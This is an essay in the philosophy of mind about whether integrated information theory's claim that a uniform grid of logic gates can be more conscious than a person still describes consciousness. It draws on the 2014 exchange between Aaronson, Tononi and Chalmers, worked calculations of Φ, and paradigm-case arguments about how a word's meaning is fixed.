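# Must a definition of consciousness match prior intuitions? How the concept can be fixed when theories disagree

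## What is a theory of consciousness supposed to tell us?

Consciousness, in the sense that philosophers and neuroscientists argue about most, is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee, the ache of a bad tooth, or the look of a red wall. A theory of consciousness is an attempt to explain which things have experiences and which of their features give rise to those experiences. Researchers have proposed many such theories, which disagree about the brain and also, sometimes wildly, about what else has experiences.

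Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies that a large, uniform grid of logic gates (the elementary switching parts of a computer) can be more conscious than a person. In 2014 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a theory with this result is no longer about consciousness and should use another word. Tononi accepted the result and kept the word. The philosopher David Chalmers replied to Aaronson that "consciousness" gets its meaning from one's own experience, not from a list of examples. The dispute is mostly about how a word comes to refer to something, and how anyone could check a theory whose subject nobody can observe from outside.

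### Experience, and what to keep apart from it

The usual definition of consciousness comes from *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974), which says that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like *for* the organism". Nagel warned that the phrase can mislead, because it refers to how things are for the subject, not to what the experience resembles. His example was the bat. Most bats find their way by sonar, a sense unlike any of ours, so we cannot work out what a bat's experience is like by imagining ourselves with webbed arms and poor eyesight. Nagel still assumed that bats have experience. Philosophers call consciousness in this sense phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from several other things also called consciousness.

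Having experiences is different from being intelligent, since we can describe a robot that behaves exactly like a person and experiences nothing. Nagel added that such a robot may be impossible, because anything complex enough to act like a person may have experiences too. If so, that is a further fact, which nobody can discover just by analysing the concept of experience. Experience also differs from wakefulness, which Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, treated as taking in information from the environment and using it to direct behaviour. A dreamer does very little of that but still has experiences. Self-awareness is different too, because it requires some thought or belief about oneself. Nagel held that animals without language or thought have experiences but no beliefs about them, so a mouse can be in pain without thinking that it is.

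Running these together misleads readers. Chalmers complained of papers that open with the mystery of experience and close with a theory of something more tractable, such as the ability to report one's mental states, leaving the reader "like the victim of a bait-and-switch". He proposed reserving "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for the abilities. Aaronson offered his own version of this idea, using separate words to clear up the confusion, almost two decades later.

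### The hard problem and the Pretty-Hard Problem

Chalmers's "hard problem" is the question of why physical processing comes with experience at all. His "easy problems", which he thought might still take a century or two to work out in detail, concern abilities such as telling stimuli apart, focusing attention, controlling behaviour and reporting on one's own states. To explain an ability, it is enough to find the mechanism that performs it. For example, someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still asks how it manages to be a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". But someone could accept a complete account of how the brain discriminates and reports colours and still ask why any of this feels like something, without making a similar mistake.

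Aaronson finds this convincing and concludes that no scientific theory could meet the demand, because whatever the physical facts, one can always imagine a universe with the same facts in which nobody experiences anything. He also thinks it perfectly reasonable to dismiss the hard problem as a distraction from neuroscience, but he objects to calling it meaningless and then claiming that a favourite theory is about to solve it.

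Aaronson himself was interested in a more modest kind of theory, one that tells us which physical systems are conscious, based on their physical organisation, without explaining why they are. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he called this the Pretty-Hard Problem of Consciousness. As he first stated the problem, the theory's answers had to agree with common sense "whenever the latter renders a verdict". He listed these verdicts: most humans are conscious; dogs and horses are too, but less so; rocks, livers, bacteria colonies and the digital computers of 2014 are not, or hardly; and a room full of people has no "mega-consciousness" over and above the people in it. A theory that got all this right could then be applied to octopuses, fetuses, brain-damaged patients and hypothetical AI systems, where common sense gives no clear answer. He knew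 of no philosophical reason why the problem should be unsolvable, though he thought humans were nowhere near solving it.

Aaronson gave common sense so much authority because no instrument detects experience, which leaves the clear cases as "basically the only test available to us". If a theory fails on those, it is not obvious what else it could get right.

Much of the later trouble starts with this condition, which makes agreement with common sense part of what counts as a solution. A theory on which walls are conscious would therefore fail to solve the problem even if walls were conscious. Chalmers, who distinguished four versions of the problem, raised this difference between agreeing with common sense and being correct, and Aaronson agreed to reword the problem so that it asks only for the correct answer. Aaronson kept the demand for agreement with clear cases as a separate opinion about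 how to judge proposed solutions. In his later slides, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) likewise asked only for a criterion of which physical systems have consciousness, and put agreement with ordinary usage in clear-cut cases among the tests, along with logic and simplicity.

### A word and the things it covers

Three terms from the philosophy of language are useful here. The *extension* of "fish" is the set of things the word is true of, which includes every trout, shark and seahorse, even those nobody has ever seen. A *paradigm case* is an example so clear that people use it to show what the word means. A parent teaching a child the word "fish" would probably point at a trout or a goldfish, not a seahorse. *Reference-fixing* is whatever determines that "fish" refers to the animals in its extension and not to some other set of things.

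For centuries English speakers called whales fish. Whether they were wrong depends on how the reference of "fish" was fixed. If the word picked out whatever shares the trout's underlying build, including gills, they were wrong, and dissecting a whale could have shown it. If it simply meant an animal that lives in the sea and swims, they were right, and zoologists later changed the word's meaning. In either case, it is hard to see what laboratory finding could show that trout are not fish.

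Aaronson treats the grid's lack of consciousness roughly as one would treat the trout's being a fish, as a clear case that a definition has to get right. Tononi treats it as a zoologist treats the belief that whales are fish, as a common opinion that was mistaken. Chalmers suggests that each of us has only ever had one clear case of consciousness to point to, our own.

The example also helps to separate three questions that are mixed together in the dispute. The first is what the word means, which is the question about the old speakers and their whales. The second is what counts as evidence for a theory. A whale's lungs are evidence about what sort of animal it is, however people talk. The third is what to call a theory's subject. A starfish is not a fish on any theory, yet the name survives. Some marine biologists now prefer "sea star", but they are still talking about the same animal.

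Aaronson first defended the common-sense condition on grounds of evidence, arguing that we have no other test. In his reply to Tononi, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he defended it on grounds of meaning. He argued that the paradigm cases come before any formal definition and guide the choice of one, so a definition that gets them wrong is "certainly talking about something else". He ended by proposing that his side speak of "paradigm-case consciousness" and Tononi's of "IIT consciousness".

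Someone can reject one of these positions and still accept another. Chalmers rejected the argument about meaning but allowed that a wildly counterintuitive prediction may count against IIT. We could also accept both new names and still not know whether there is something it is like to be the grid.

### Three theories, three different lists

One reason to want a theory of consciousness, given by Tononi and Koch (2014) in *Consciousness*, is that correlations between brain activity and experience leave even basic facts unexplained. For example, the cerebral cortex gives rise to consciousness and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, does not, although the cerebellum has more neurons (about 69 billion against 16 billion, by Tononi's figures) and looks just as complicated. Correlations found in human brains are also of doubtful use for things that have no such brain.

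According to IIT, consciousness is a system's integrated cause-effect structure, and Φ (phi) measures how far the causal structure of the whole exceeds that of its parts. According to the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, information is conscious when it enters a central workspace that makes it available to the mind's many specialised unconscious processors. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the subject also represents itself as being in that state.

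All three theories count an awake adult as conscious, but they disagree about the uniform grid. Each gate exchanges signals with its neighbours, which is enough for a high Φ if the grid is large, so integrated information theory counts such a grid as conscious. But the grid has no central workspace and does not represent its own states, so it has no experience according to the other two theories.

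The theories' verdicts are reversed for a computer simulation of a brain. In his reply to Aaronson, Tononi held that a conventional computer simulating Aaronson's brain, down to the neurons and synapses, would be unconscious, though it would report everything that Aaronson reports. On IIT, consciousness depends on physical wiring, and the computer has the wrong wiring. Global workspace and higher-order theories, as most people read them, concern what a system does with its information, and a faithful simulation does the same things with it as the brain does. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, Tononi's co-author, drew a similar consequence from IIT in the comments under Aaronson's answer. On the 2014 version of the theory, a network in which signals travel only from input to output has a Φ of zero and is a "true zombie", while a heavily interconnected network that performs the same function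 is conscious, and no one could tell the two apart by behaviour alone.

Theories of consciousness also disagree about simple animals. If an animal's brain broadcasts information widely but cannot represent its own mental states, the animal is conscious according to global workspace theory but not according to a higher-order theory. Some defenders of higher-order theories, however, say the self-representation they require is so simple that nearly any animal is capable of it. Nagel's animals, which have experiences but no beliefs about them, are among the disputed cases.

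Chalmers would object that global workspace theory explains access to information but not experience itself. That seems fair as a complaint about the hard problem. But the Pretty-Hard Problem is only to determine which systems are conscious, and all three theories offer different answers to that, or at least the beginnings of answers.

### The exchange of May and June 2014

The dispute began in a comment thread on Aaronson's blog, where he voiced doubts about IIT and the physicist Max Tegmark, an enthusiast for the theory, challenged him to support them with a calculation. Aaronson had already tried a cruder version of his objection on Tononi in person, at a conference in Puerto Rico that winter. As Aaronson remembered it, Tononi told him not to approach IIT like a mathematician, but to start "from the inside", with experience as we find it, and only then build general theories.

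In the post, published in May 2014, Aaronson described a system that only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, an operation closely related to the error-correcting codes in DVD players. He argued that its Φ could exceed that of a human brain without limit as the system grew. In clarifications added on 22 May, he granted that his case rests on the axiom that, whatever "consciousness" means exactly, humans have more of it than DVD players do. If anyone rejected the axiom, he would define a new word for the quality he was interested in. By 24 May, Chalmers had replied in the comments that he liked the post. He also proposed his distinctions between versions of the Pretty-Hard Problem and said he would wait for Tononi before reaching a definite view.

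Tononi replied the following week with a 14-page piece titled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". He had minor complaints about Aaronson's calculations, which used an outdated definition of Φ, but he accepted the main point. He added that even a plain two-dimensional square grid of gates would be conscious. Aaronson published the reply with his own answer, in which he identified four arguments for accepting IIT despite the grid and rejected each of them.

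Chalmers returned with two long comments under that answer. In one he was inclined to think that Aaronson's criticisms had force, and suggested that Tononi's list of the essential features of experience might leave something out, such as that an experience is always available to a subject who can use it. In the other he defended IIT against the charge of being counterintuitive and made his point about where the word gets its meaning. Koch also commented, to correct what he saw as mistakes about the theory. He wrote, among other things, that IIT does not imply that a cerebellum on its own would be unconscious, but explains why patients who lose theirs do not complain of losing consciousness. He agreed with Aaronson that the theory's conclusion about simple networks of gates was "very counterintuitive", but stood by it.

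The discussion continued on 25 June, when Aaronson introduced two letters from Virgil Griffith in *Integrated Information Theory*. Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate on IIT under Koch, agreed with Aaronson that a high Φ could at most be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

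## Why does integrated information theory rate a uniform grid above a person?

Integrated information theory starts with experience, then moves to brains and logic gates. The first step is to look, by introspection, for features that every possible experience must have. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) lists five, in addition to a "zeroth" axiom that experience exists. An experience exists for whoever has it (intrinsicality), it is specific (information), it is one whole (integration), it has a definite border (exclusion), and it has parts that are related to one another (composition). The paper's example is waking from dreamless sleep to see a white wall, a bed and one's own body. The left side of the scene does not appear separately from the right, the scene leaves out the wall behind one's head, and the body lies on the bed.

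Each axiom then becomes a postulate, a requirement on physical systems. This step assumes that to exist physically is to have causal power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. So a conscious system must have causal power over itself. It must have this power as a whole, so that cutting the system anywhere destroys some of that power. Tononi and Koch exclude heaps of sand and groups of people for this reason. The system must also have a definite border, which the theory draws around whichever set of parts is hardest to divide. Any overlapping set that is easier to divide has no experience of its own.

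None of these requirements concerns intelligence, behaviour, senses or being alive, so a grid of gates can meet them all. Albantakis and colleagues hold that anything that meets them is conscious.

In integrated information theory, how conscious a system is depends on Φ, and even people close to the theory have complained about how it gets from its postulates to a formula for Φ. Aaronson found only general discussion of the postulates in the papers he read, after which "Φ just sort of appeared at some point". He asked why the formula divides a system into two parts and never three, and why it kept changing if the postulates determine it. Griffith, who had worked on the theory for six and a half years, agreed "110%" that the missing derivation was "a pothole". The 2022 version partly answers these complaints. It allows divisions into any number of parts, and it uses a measure of information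 that, according to Albantakis and colleagues, is the only one with three properties they want. Someone who wanted different properties could end up with a different measure.

### Calculating Φ by hand

Aaronson used an early definition of Φ, which is much simpler than the current one. Take a system of n variables and a rule that updates them all at once, and divide the variables into two groups, A and B. To find the *effective information* from A to B, written EI(A→B), hold B's inputs at their current values, choose A's inputs at random, and measure the entropy of B's outputs. Entropy here is a measure, in bits, of how much the outputs vary. If B ignores A, its outputs never change and the entropy is zero. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

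Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A system is only as integrated as its weakest link, so Tononi defined Φ by the system's weakest cut. To find that cut, he divided each sum by the number of variables in the smaller group and chose the cut with the lowest result. Φ is the undivided sum for that cut. The division is needed to compare cuts because cutting off a single variable always gives a low sum, since one variable has very little entropy to contribute.

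Here is a small case. Four variables, y1 to y4, each take a value from 0 to 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 5, which means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 5. The new values, z1 to z4, are:

z1 = z2 = y1 + y2 + y3 + y4

z3 = z4 = y1 + 2y2 + 4y3 + 3y4

Cut the system between the first two variables and the last two. If we fix y3 and y4 and choose y1 and y2 at random, z3 is equally likely to take any of its five values, which gives log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. Since z4 always equals z3, it adds nothing. The other direction also gives 2.32 bits, so the sum is 4.64, and dividing by two gives 2.32. There are seven possible cuts in all:

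| Cut | Bits in each direction | Sum | Sum divided by size of smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 from 3, 4 | 2.32 | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| 1, 3 from 2, 4 | 4.64 | 9.29 | 4.64 |
| 1, 4 from 2, 3 | 4.64 | 9.29 | 4.64 |
| Any one variable from the other three (four cuts) | 2.32 | 4.64 | 4.64 |

The cut we started with has the lowest value in the last column, so Φ is 2 log2 5, or about 4.64 bits. Φ could be at most 9.29 bits, the total information that four such variables can hold.

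Aaronson proved a general version of this. He took a Vandermonde matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is i to the power j−1, kept the top half of its rows, and wrote each of them twice. With n variables and arithmetic modulo a large enough prime p, the resulting system has

Φ = (n/2) log2 p

which is half of all the information in the system and grows without limit as n grows. At about 10^14 variables, a number he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would be higher than any plausible upper limit for a human brain.

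Aaronson wrote each row twice because the ordinary Vandermonde matrix mixes its inputs so thoroughly that every cut ties for the lowest value, and the definition had no rule for choosing among them. Depending on the choice, Φ could be anything from 2 log2 p to n log2 p. Repeating the rows halved the mixing but made Φ definite and large, which Aaronson took as a sign that the definition was fragile. The 2022 version breaks ties by using the cut with the largest undivided value. Under the old definition, the same rule would give the ordinary matrix a Φ of n log2 p.

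The unlimited growth of Φ also depends on dividing by the size of the smaller group. Without that step, cutting off one variable would keep Φ at or below 2 log2 p, however large the system was. But defenders of the theory can hardly drop the step, because this would also limit a brain's Φ to the few bits that one of its elements can exchange with the rest.

### Expanders, grids and lines

In the matrix system, every output depends on nearly every input. Real logic gates connect to only a few others, so one might expect Φ to fall when the system is built as a physical circuit. Tononi insisted that a matrix, being an abstraction, has no Φ, and that only the physical circuit does.

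Aaronson's answer was the *expander graph*, a network with few connections per node but no bottlenecks. The kind he described has two sides of n nodes each, and any k nodes on the left connect to noticeably more than k on the right, unless they already connect to all of them. Three connections per node are enough. Engineers already use such networks, built from simple gates, in error-correcting codes. Aaronson did not prove that a physical expander has a high Φ, but he said he felt safe asserting that a provable example could be constructed with some work.

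The square grid that Tononi offered is even simpler and consists of XOR gates. An XOR gate with two inputs outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so flipping either input always flips the output. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so its output often stays the same when one input changes. This difference affects Φ. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) reports the average Φ over a network's possible states, under the 2014 version of the theory, as 3.0 for three XOR gates and 0.277 for three AND gates.

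Aaronson estimated that Φ is about √n for a square grid of n gates. A cut down the middle of a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates leaves half a million gates on each side, but the two halves touch only along the cut, where 1,000 gates face 1,000 others. In a single update, one half can influence the other only across that boundary. A grid with a hundred times as many gates has only ten times as much contact along the cut, and so about ten times the Φ. If the gates are in a single line, a cut in the middle breaks just one link, however long the line is, so Φ stays at a small constant. These are estimates of how Φ grows, given without proof.

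Aaronson had written that by the theory's standards the line "would not be conscious". Koch corrected him in the comments, saying that the line's Φ is not zero and that even a photodiode connected to one bit of memory has a minimal experience, of "this" as opposed to "not this". Aaronson replied that he had never said the Φ was zero, only that lengthening the line does not raise it, and that this was enough for his argument. Tononi now seems less willing to call tiny systems conscious. In *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists* (2025), he and Melanie Boly call the very small systems around the brain's main one "ontological dust" and say that they would not be conscious in any meaningful way.

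In his June post, Aaronson said he could live with a theory that gives a little consciousness to everything. He objected to how arbitrary the amounts were, as if a theory of temperature had made an ice cube hotter than the Sun but a popsicle colder.

If we describe each of the brain's roughly 85 billion neurons as simply firing or not firing, the early definition limits the brain's Φ to one bit per neuron, or 85 billion bits. By the √n estimate, a grid needs around 7 × 10^21 gates to be sure of exceeding that limit. The brain's actual Φ is probably well below the limit, in which case a far smaller grid would do. A more detailed description of neurons would raise the limit, but a large enough grid would still exceed the brain's Φ, because a grid's Φ grows without bound as gates are added.

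### What later versions of the theory changed

The definition of Φ has changed again since the exchange of 2014. The second version of the theory considered only a system's causes, while the 2014 version required both causes and effects and was the first to state the axioms explicitly. The 2022 version uses two quantities. Small phi, written φs, measures how much a system loses when cut at its weakest point, and it determines which set of parts is conscious. Big Φ measures how much consciousness that set has. It is the sum of the values of all the system's *distinctions* and *relations*. A distinction is a group of parts that has its own irreducible cause and effect within the system, and a relation is a way in which these causes and effects overlap.

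Under the newer rules, a network whose signals only travel forward still scores zero, because some of its parts affect others without being affected in return. Both of Aaronson's own examples are such networks: a circuit that multiplies its input by a matrix once and then stops, and an expander that passes signals from left to right. Aaronson had anticipated this problem and suggested feeding each output back in as the next input. That removes the automatic zero but does not determine the new value. The grid does not need this change, because neighbouring gates affect each other.

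The zero is itself hard to accept, since a forward-only network can do whatever a looped one does. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate how systems that do the same thing can get different values, using three machines that count eight coins and then open a tollbooth gate. All three have three binary units and go through equivalent sequences of states. The first has a Φ of 21.01, the second has 3.64, and the third has a φs of zero and breaks up into two smaller systems. A higher Φ need not reflect a practical advantage such as getting by with less memory, since *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes cases in which the forward-only copy has exactly as many states as the original.

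The 2022 paper's closest calculation to one for a grid compares two networks of six units. Φ is 7.65 for a ring where each unit copies the one before it, but 6,747 for a densely connected lattice, because the lattice has 24 distinctions and over 600,000 relations among them. Lengthening the ring does not raise its φs, which is reminiscent of Aaronson's line.

The lattice is not a uniform grid, though, because its units have different connections. Both Albantakis and colleagues and Tononi and Boly think that a large system needs specialised units to achieve a high Φ. Noisy or redundant units can also make a large system score lower than a smaller part of itself. So a grid of identical gates may have a lower Φ under the current definition than Aaronson's estimate suggests. It may also have a far higher one, since the maximum number of relations among n units is 2^(2^n − 1) − 1, which for six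 units is already a 19-digit number. Albantakis and colleagues say that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units, so we have no calculated value for a large grid, only Tononi's acceptance of the result.

No one has computed Φ for a human brain either, so no one has compared a grid's value with a person's. Aaronson noted that we lack a full wiring diagram of the brain, that it is unclear which variables to use (firing or not firing, firing rates, levels of neurotransmitters), and that the number of ways to cut the network in two grows exponentially with its size. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, that number has nearly five billion digits. Researchers instead stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its electrical response. According to Tononi and Boly, the response is complex in people who are awake or dreaming and simple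 in dreamless sleep, but they call this index only a "crude proxy" for integrated information.

It is also unclear what the comparison means. In Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, the philosopher Adam Pautz asked what it is for a grid to have a greater "amount" of consciousness than we do, since it surely does not have ten times as many experiences or hear sounds ten times louder. One answer, based on the 2022 paper, is that the amount is the sum of the distinctions and relations, or roughly how much structure the experience has. On that reading, the claim is that an experience of nothing but empty space could have more structure than everything a person sees, hears and thinks at a given moment.

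### Staring at a blank wall

Tononi tried to make this believable in the essay he sent to Aaronson. He asked the reader to look at a blank screen. The experience seems empty, but we are immediately aware of all the locations on the screen, including which are to the left or right of others and which are close together or far apart, without calculating any of it. Tononi argued that some physical mechanism must specify all these relations through its causal power, and that a two-dimensional grid does so whether its elements are on or off. In his view, the grid is needed less to represent space for an observer than "to create it, from its own intrinsic perspective".

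Aaronson first responded that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. He later apologised for suggesting that Tononi had made such a simple mistake, and said he had been unable to work out Tononi's argument. Some readers thought Tononi was appealing to the brain, where the areas that seem to matter for consciousness look a lot like grids.

Aaronson also asked why a line of gates should have almost no experience, when we are aware of many points in a definite order as we stare at a rope. If the answer is that the brain contains important flat structures, he asked, why don't its long, thin nerve fibres count as well? A commenter under his June post questioned whether our experience is that rich. We may work out the relations between points only when we attend to them, and experiments with very brief flashes suggest that people get more information from an image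 the longer they see it.

Five years later, Haun and Tononi (2019) made the argument much more precise in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, which tried to explain spatial experience with the theory's own tools. As Tononi and Boly summarise the work, experienced space consists of "spots", regions of any size that we can pick out with our attention. Every spot overlaps itself, some spots include others, some overlap partially, and two that overlap partially fuse into a larger one. The distance between two spots is the smallest spot that connects to both. Haun and Tononi showed that the distinctions and relations in a grid fit together in the same way, and much of the back of the cortex is organised in grids.

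In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi modelled a grid-like brain area and a similar network with no sideways connections between its units. Both could represent where a stimulus was and direct the eyes to it. According to IIT, only the one with the sideways connections can account for the way space feels.

There is also some experimental support. Damage to grid-like visual areas can remove part of experienced space so completely that patients do not notice anything missing. In one experiment that Tononi and Boly describe, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together, which should temporarily strengthen the connections between the corresponding places in the cortex. Afterwards, people saw the space between two other, more distant spots as contracted. In an exploratory study of experienced meditators, states of "pure presence", which people describe as vast, empty and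 luminous, came with a drop in the brain's electrical activity. That would fit the prediction that a grid can support an experience of space while almost inactive.

I expect many theories to predict the effects of damage, since any theory on which we see with the visual cortex does. The experiment with the flashes is more interesting because it is supposed to change the connections and not the activity, although the researchers presumed that the activity stayed the same. But all these grids are in the brains of people who are conscious anyway. Tononi and Boly accept that evidence for the theory must come from adults who can report their experiences, and a grid of XOR gates cannot report anything. Even if grids explain why our experience is spatial, a grid on its own might have no experience.

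The nearest thing to a reply about the rope is the theory's newer account of time, which covers experiences that run along a line. We hear a melody as a series of moments in one direction, and Tononi and Boly attribute this to "directed grids", whose units have causes and effects that overlap in only one direction. They admit there is no clear evidence yet of where such grids are in the brain, and the account does not specify how much experience a line of gates would have by itself.

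### From necessary to sufficient

Chalmers, commenting under Aaronson's reply, thought Aaronson had not quite got the wall argument right and reconstructed it. In his version, the grid has certain properties, such as structure and integrated information, conscious systems have these properties, and having them is enough for consciousness, so the grid is conscious. The weak point in this version is the claim that the properties are enough, which Chalmers called a speculative inference from the claim that conscious systems have them. Every experience may be unified and structured, but it does not follow that everything unified and structured is an experience.

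Albantakis and colleagues defend that step by arguing that their list of axioms is complete. They consider other candidates, including a sense of self, emotion, the experience of space, and the distinction between subject and object. They reject each because we can conceive of an experience without it, and some people have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. They conclude that since no other property is essential to experience, no other physical property is required for it.

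I don't think that conclusion follows. Introspection can tell us what experiences are like, but it is a poor guide to what they depend on. Nobody could discover by introspection that we black out within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain. Tononi and Boly class the blood supply as a background condition, so this is not a counterexample to the theory. But consciousness could have another requirement that introspection doesn't reveal, and the grid might not meet it.

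Chalmers thought IIT might be missing a feature of experience, its availability to a subject who can use it, which would make a sixth axiom. He did not know how to express this in terms of information or computation, but thought it might capture the difference between a grid and a visual system. A visual system's information guides what the animal does next, unlike the grid's. Defenders of IIT would probably reply that experience already exists "for itself" under their axiom of intrinsicality, which does not require a separate subject. They would also object to the word "use", because they hold that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. Accepting Chalmers's axiom would mean giving up that principle, and perhaps also IIT's verdict on computers.

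Chalmers also doubted that a high Φ is necessary. Someone looking at a scene while listening to unrelated music through headphones has a rich experience, but the parts of the brain responsible for seeing and hearing may share very little information at that moment. Tononi and Boly discuss a similar case, a flash together with a bang, and say that we experience a single "flashbang". They may well be right, but Chalmers was concerned with how much the two systems are integrated. He granted that they can affect each other and that this raises their integration, but he saw no reason to think the increase is large. If it is small, a person could have a vivid experience with quite a low Φ, though someone would have to work through the details to find out.

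## Does a theory with this result still describe consciousness?

In his first post, Aaronson called integrated information theory "demonstrably wrong", which doesn't fit well with his later charge that it isn't about consciousness at all. Someone who thinks a whale is a fish has a false belief about whales, but someone who uses "fish" for anything that floats is only using the word confusingly. If the later charge is right, Φ may be a good measure of something else, and Tononi's mistake is calling it consciousness.

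Set out in steps, Aaronson's argument is:

1. Before anyone has a theory, what people mean by "conscious" consists largely of paradigm cases. You are conscious, and a rock, a wall and Microsoft Word are not.
2. A proposed definition has to agree with the paradigm cases before anyone uses it to settle hard ones.
3. A definition that gets the paradigm cases badly wrong defines something else, which should have another name.
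4. Integrated information theory gets them badly wrong, because it ranks a grid of logic gates above a person.
5. So the theory defines something other than consciousness.

### Parabolas, ice and boiling water

Aaronson supported the first three steps with an analogy from calculus. Roughly, a function is continuous if its graph has no breaks. In the definition students learn, a function is continuous if you can keep the error in its output within any tolerance, however small, by keeping the input close enough.

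Aaronson imagined announcing a better definition of continuity. Under this definition, the floor function, which rounds every number down to a whole number and so climbs in steps, is continuous, while x² is discontinuous only at 17.5 and 42. Nobody would accept this as a discovery about x². The standard definition also has surprising results. For example, x sin(1/x) swings up and down infinitely often as x approaches zero but is still continuous there, while sin(1/x) is not. Aaronson explained that we can trust the standard definition about strange functions because ordinary ones like x² guided the choice of it. In his comparison, fetuses, coma patients, fish and hypothetical AIs are to a theory of consciousness what the strange functions are to a definition of continuity.

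His other analogy was a new kind of thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. He wrote that we use "heat" to mean "whatever it is that boiling water has more of than ice", so putting the thermometer in a kettle tests the thermometer, not the water. Physicists could later define heat by the motion of molecules, which is nothing like our everyday idea of it, because their definition agreed with common sense that boiling water is hotter than ice. If it had disagreed, they would have found a different quantity and should have called it something else.

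The calculus example also shows that a definition can get every paradigm case right and still define the wrong thing. Aaronson listed 3x, x² and sin x as clearly continuous, and the floor function and 1/x at zero as clearly not. Two other properties sort these five functions the same way: having a definite slope everywhere, and never skipping a value on the way from one height to another. They differ from continuity only over less ordinary functions, such as |x|, which is continuous but has a corner at zero, and sin(1/x), which never skips a value but isn't continuous. Aaronson accepted that getting the paradigm cases right isn't enough. He said that a definition which does so "might be" picking out what we meant, and his argument requires only that we reject a definition which gets them wrong.

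Sicco Naets, a commenter under the first post, thought the demand absurd and asked how intuitive quantum mechanics or relativity is. Aaronson replied that physicists first checked that both theories gave the old results in familiar conditions, and that chaos theory must not imply that Halley's comet is unpredictable over the span of human civilisation. He compared a theory of consciousness that fails on clear cases to a theory of morality on which murdering people for thrills is fine and helping old ladies across the street is the ultimate evil, which nobody would use to resolve a difficult dilemma.

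The reply is partly right, but relativity only had to recover what people had measured. It rejected the belief that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone, which had seemed obvious. Nobody has measured whether a grid has experiences, so our confident belief that it has none could be another that a correct theory would reject.

Aaronson's answer to comparisons with Copernicus applies here too. He argued that scientists can overrule intuition once they have an agreed definition, but that we are still trying to agree on what "consciousness" means. People can know whether a word applies to a clear case before they can define the word. They knew that x² was continuous, for example, long before they could define continuity. We can be certain in the same way that the grid isn't conscious only if it is as clear a case as x².

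### A conscious bag of potato chips

Aaronson went furthest in a comment replying to Chalmers, who had pointed out that a theory might clash with our intuitions and still be correct. Aaronson imagined the world's thousand wisest people assuring him that a theory had turned out to be correct even though it implied that a bag of potato chips is more conscious than you or me. He wrote that he would not fear he had killed conscious beings by eating chips. He would conclude that the wise people meant something different by "conscious" and ask them to explain their discovery without using the word.

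He also described the opposite case, an improved measure, Φ′, that is tiny for livers, existing computers and his matrix system, large for human brains, and somewhat smaller for the brains of chimpanzees and dolphins. If, after years of study, nobody could build anything with a high Φ′ that didn't seem to look and act like a brain, he couldn't rule out that Φ′ measures what he means by consciousness, and he would want to know its value for fetuses and AIs. But if something quite unlike a brain did have experiences, a measure that correctly detected them would fail this test.

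Aaronson couldn't describe any evidence that would convince him both that the bag has some property and that this property is what he had always meant by "consciousness". Elsewhere he was less strict. He told Naets that defenders of a strange theory might persuade him that his intuitions about the word were badly broken. And he told Chalmers that a theory which grossly violates the paradigm cases has a "severe and possibly-insurmountable hurdle to overcome". A good enough theory might overcome that hurdle, so this milder view gives Tononi no reason to rename anything. Tononi has a reason only if the paradigm cases fix what the word means.

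The potato chips are also an easier counterexample than the grid. Aaronson had no reason to think that a bag of them has a high Φ, and integrated information theory would probably treat it like a heap of sand, which has no experience of its own. People also don't learn the word "conscious" by being told that XOR gates aren't conscious. A commenter under the reply to Tononi, signing as Will, suggested splitting the question up. On his reading, the theory matches common sense in implying that a grid can't feel pain or smell a rose. The two conflict only over whether a grid can experience two-dimensional space, and Will tentatively asked whether this was a strange case like x sin(1/x).

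Aaronson thought a grid was clearly not conscious because it does nothing we would want to call intelligent. It is sensible to infer this from our judgment that walls and rocks are not conscious. But we would normally say that someone who rejects that inference disagrees with us, not that they have misunderstood the word "conscious".

It is also unclear which side should give up the word "consciousness". Aaronson at first offered to coin a new word himself, but in the thermometer example the physicist with the strange new quantity has to rename it. His final "two-state solution" gave each side a new term, "paradigm-case consciousness" for his own kind and "IIT consciousness" for the other. Both terms still contain the disputed word, so they leave open whether IIT consciousness is a kind of consciousness. If it is, Tononi hasn't changed the subject. Aaronson presumably thinks it is consciousness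 only in name, as fool's gold is gold only in name.

### Changing the subject

The philosopher Susan Stebbing had made a similar argument about solidity in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). The physicist Arthur Eddington had written in the 1920s that a wooden plank has no real solidity because it is mostly empty space. Stebbing replied that "solid" is just our word for a way in which a plank resembles a block of marble and a cricket ball, and differs from a sponge or the holes in a net. Physicists can tell us what makes planks solid, but if planks aren't solid, it's hard to know what Eddington was saying they lack.

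By the 1950s this was known as the paradigm-case argument, and Antony Flew was using it to defend free will. We teach someone what "of his own free will" means with examples like a man who marries the woman he wants to marry, without pressure from anyone. Flew concluded that some people do act of their own free will, whatever we discover about the causes of their actions.

The paradigm-case argument works only for words that mean little more than "like that". People once taught their children the word "witch" by pointing at women, but those women weren't witches, because the word also implied magical powers and they had none. J. W. N. Watkins published "Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument" in 1957, and the argument never regained its popularity.

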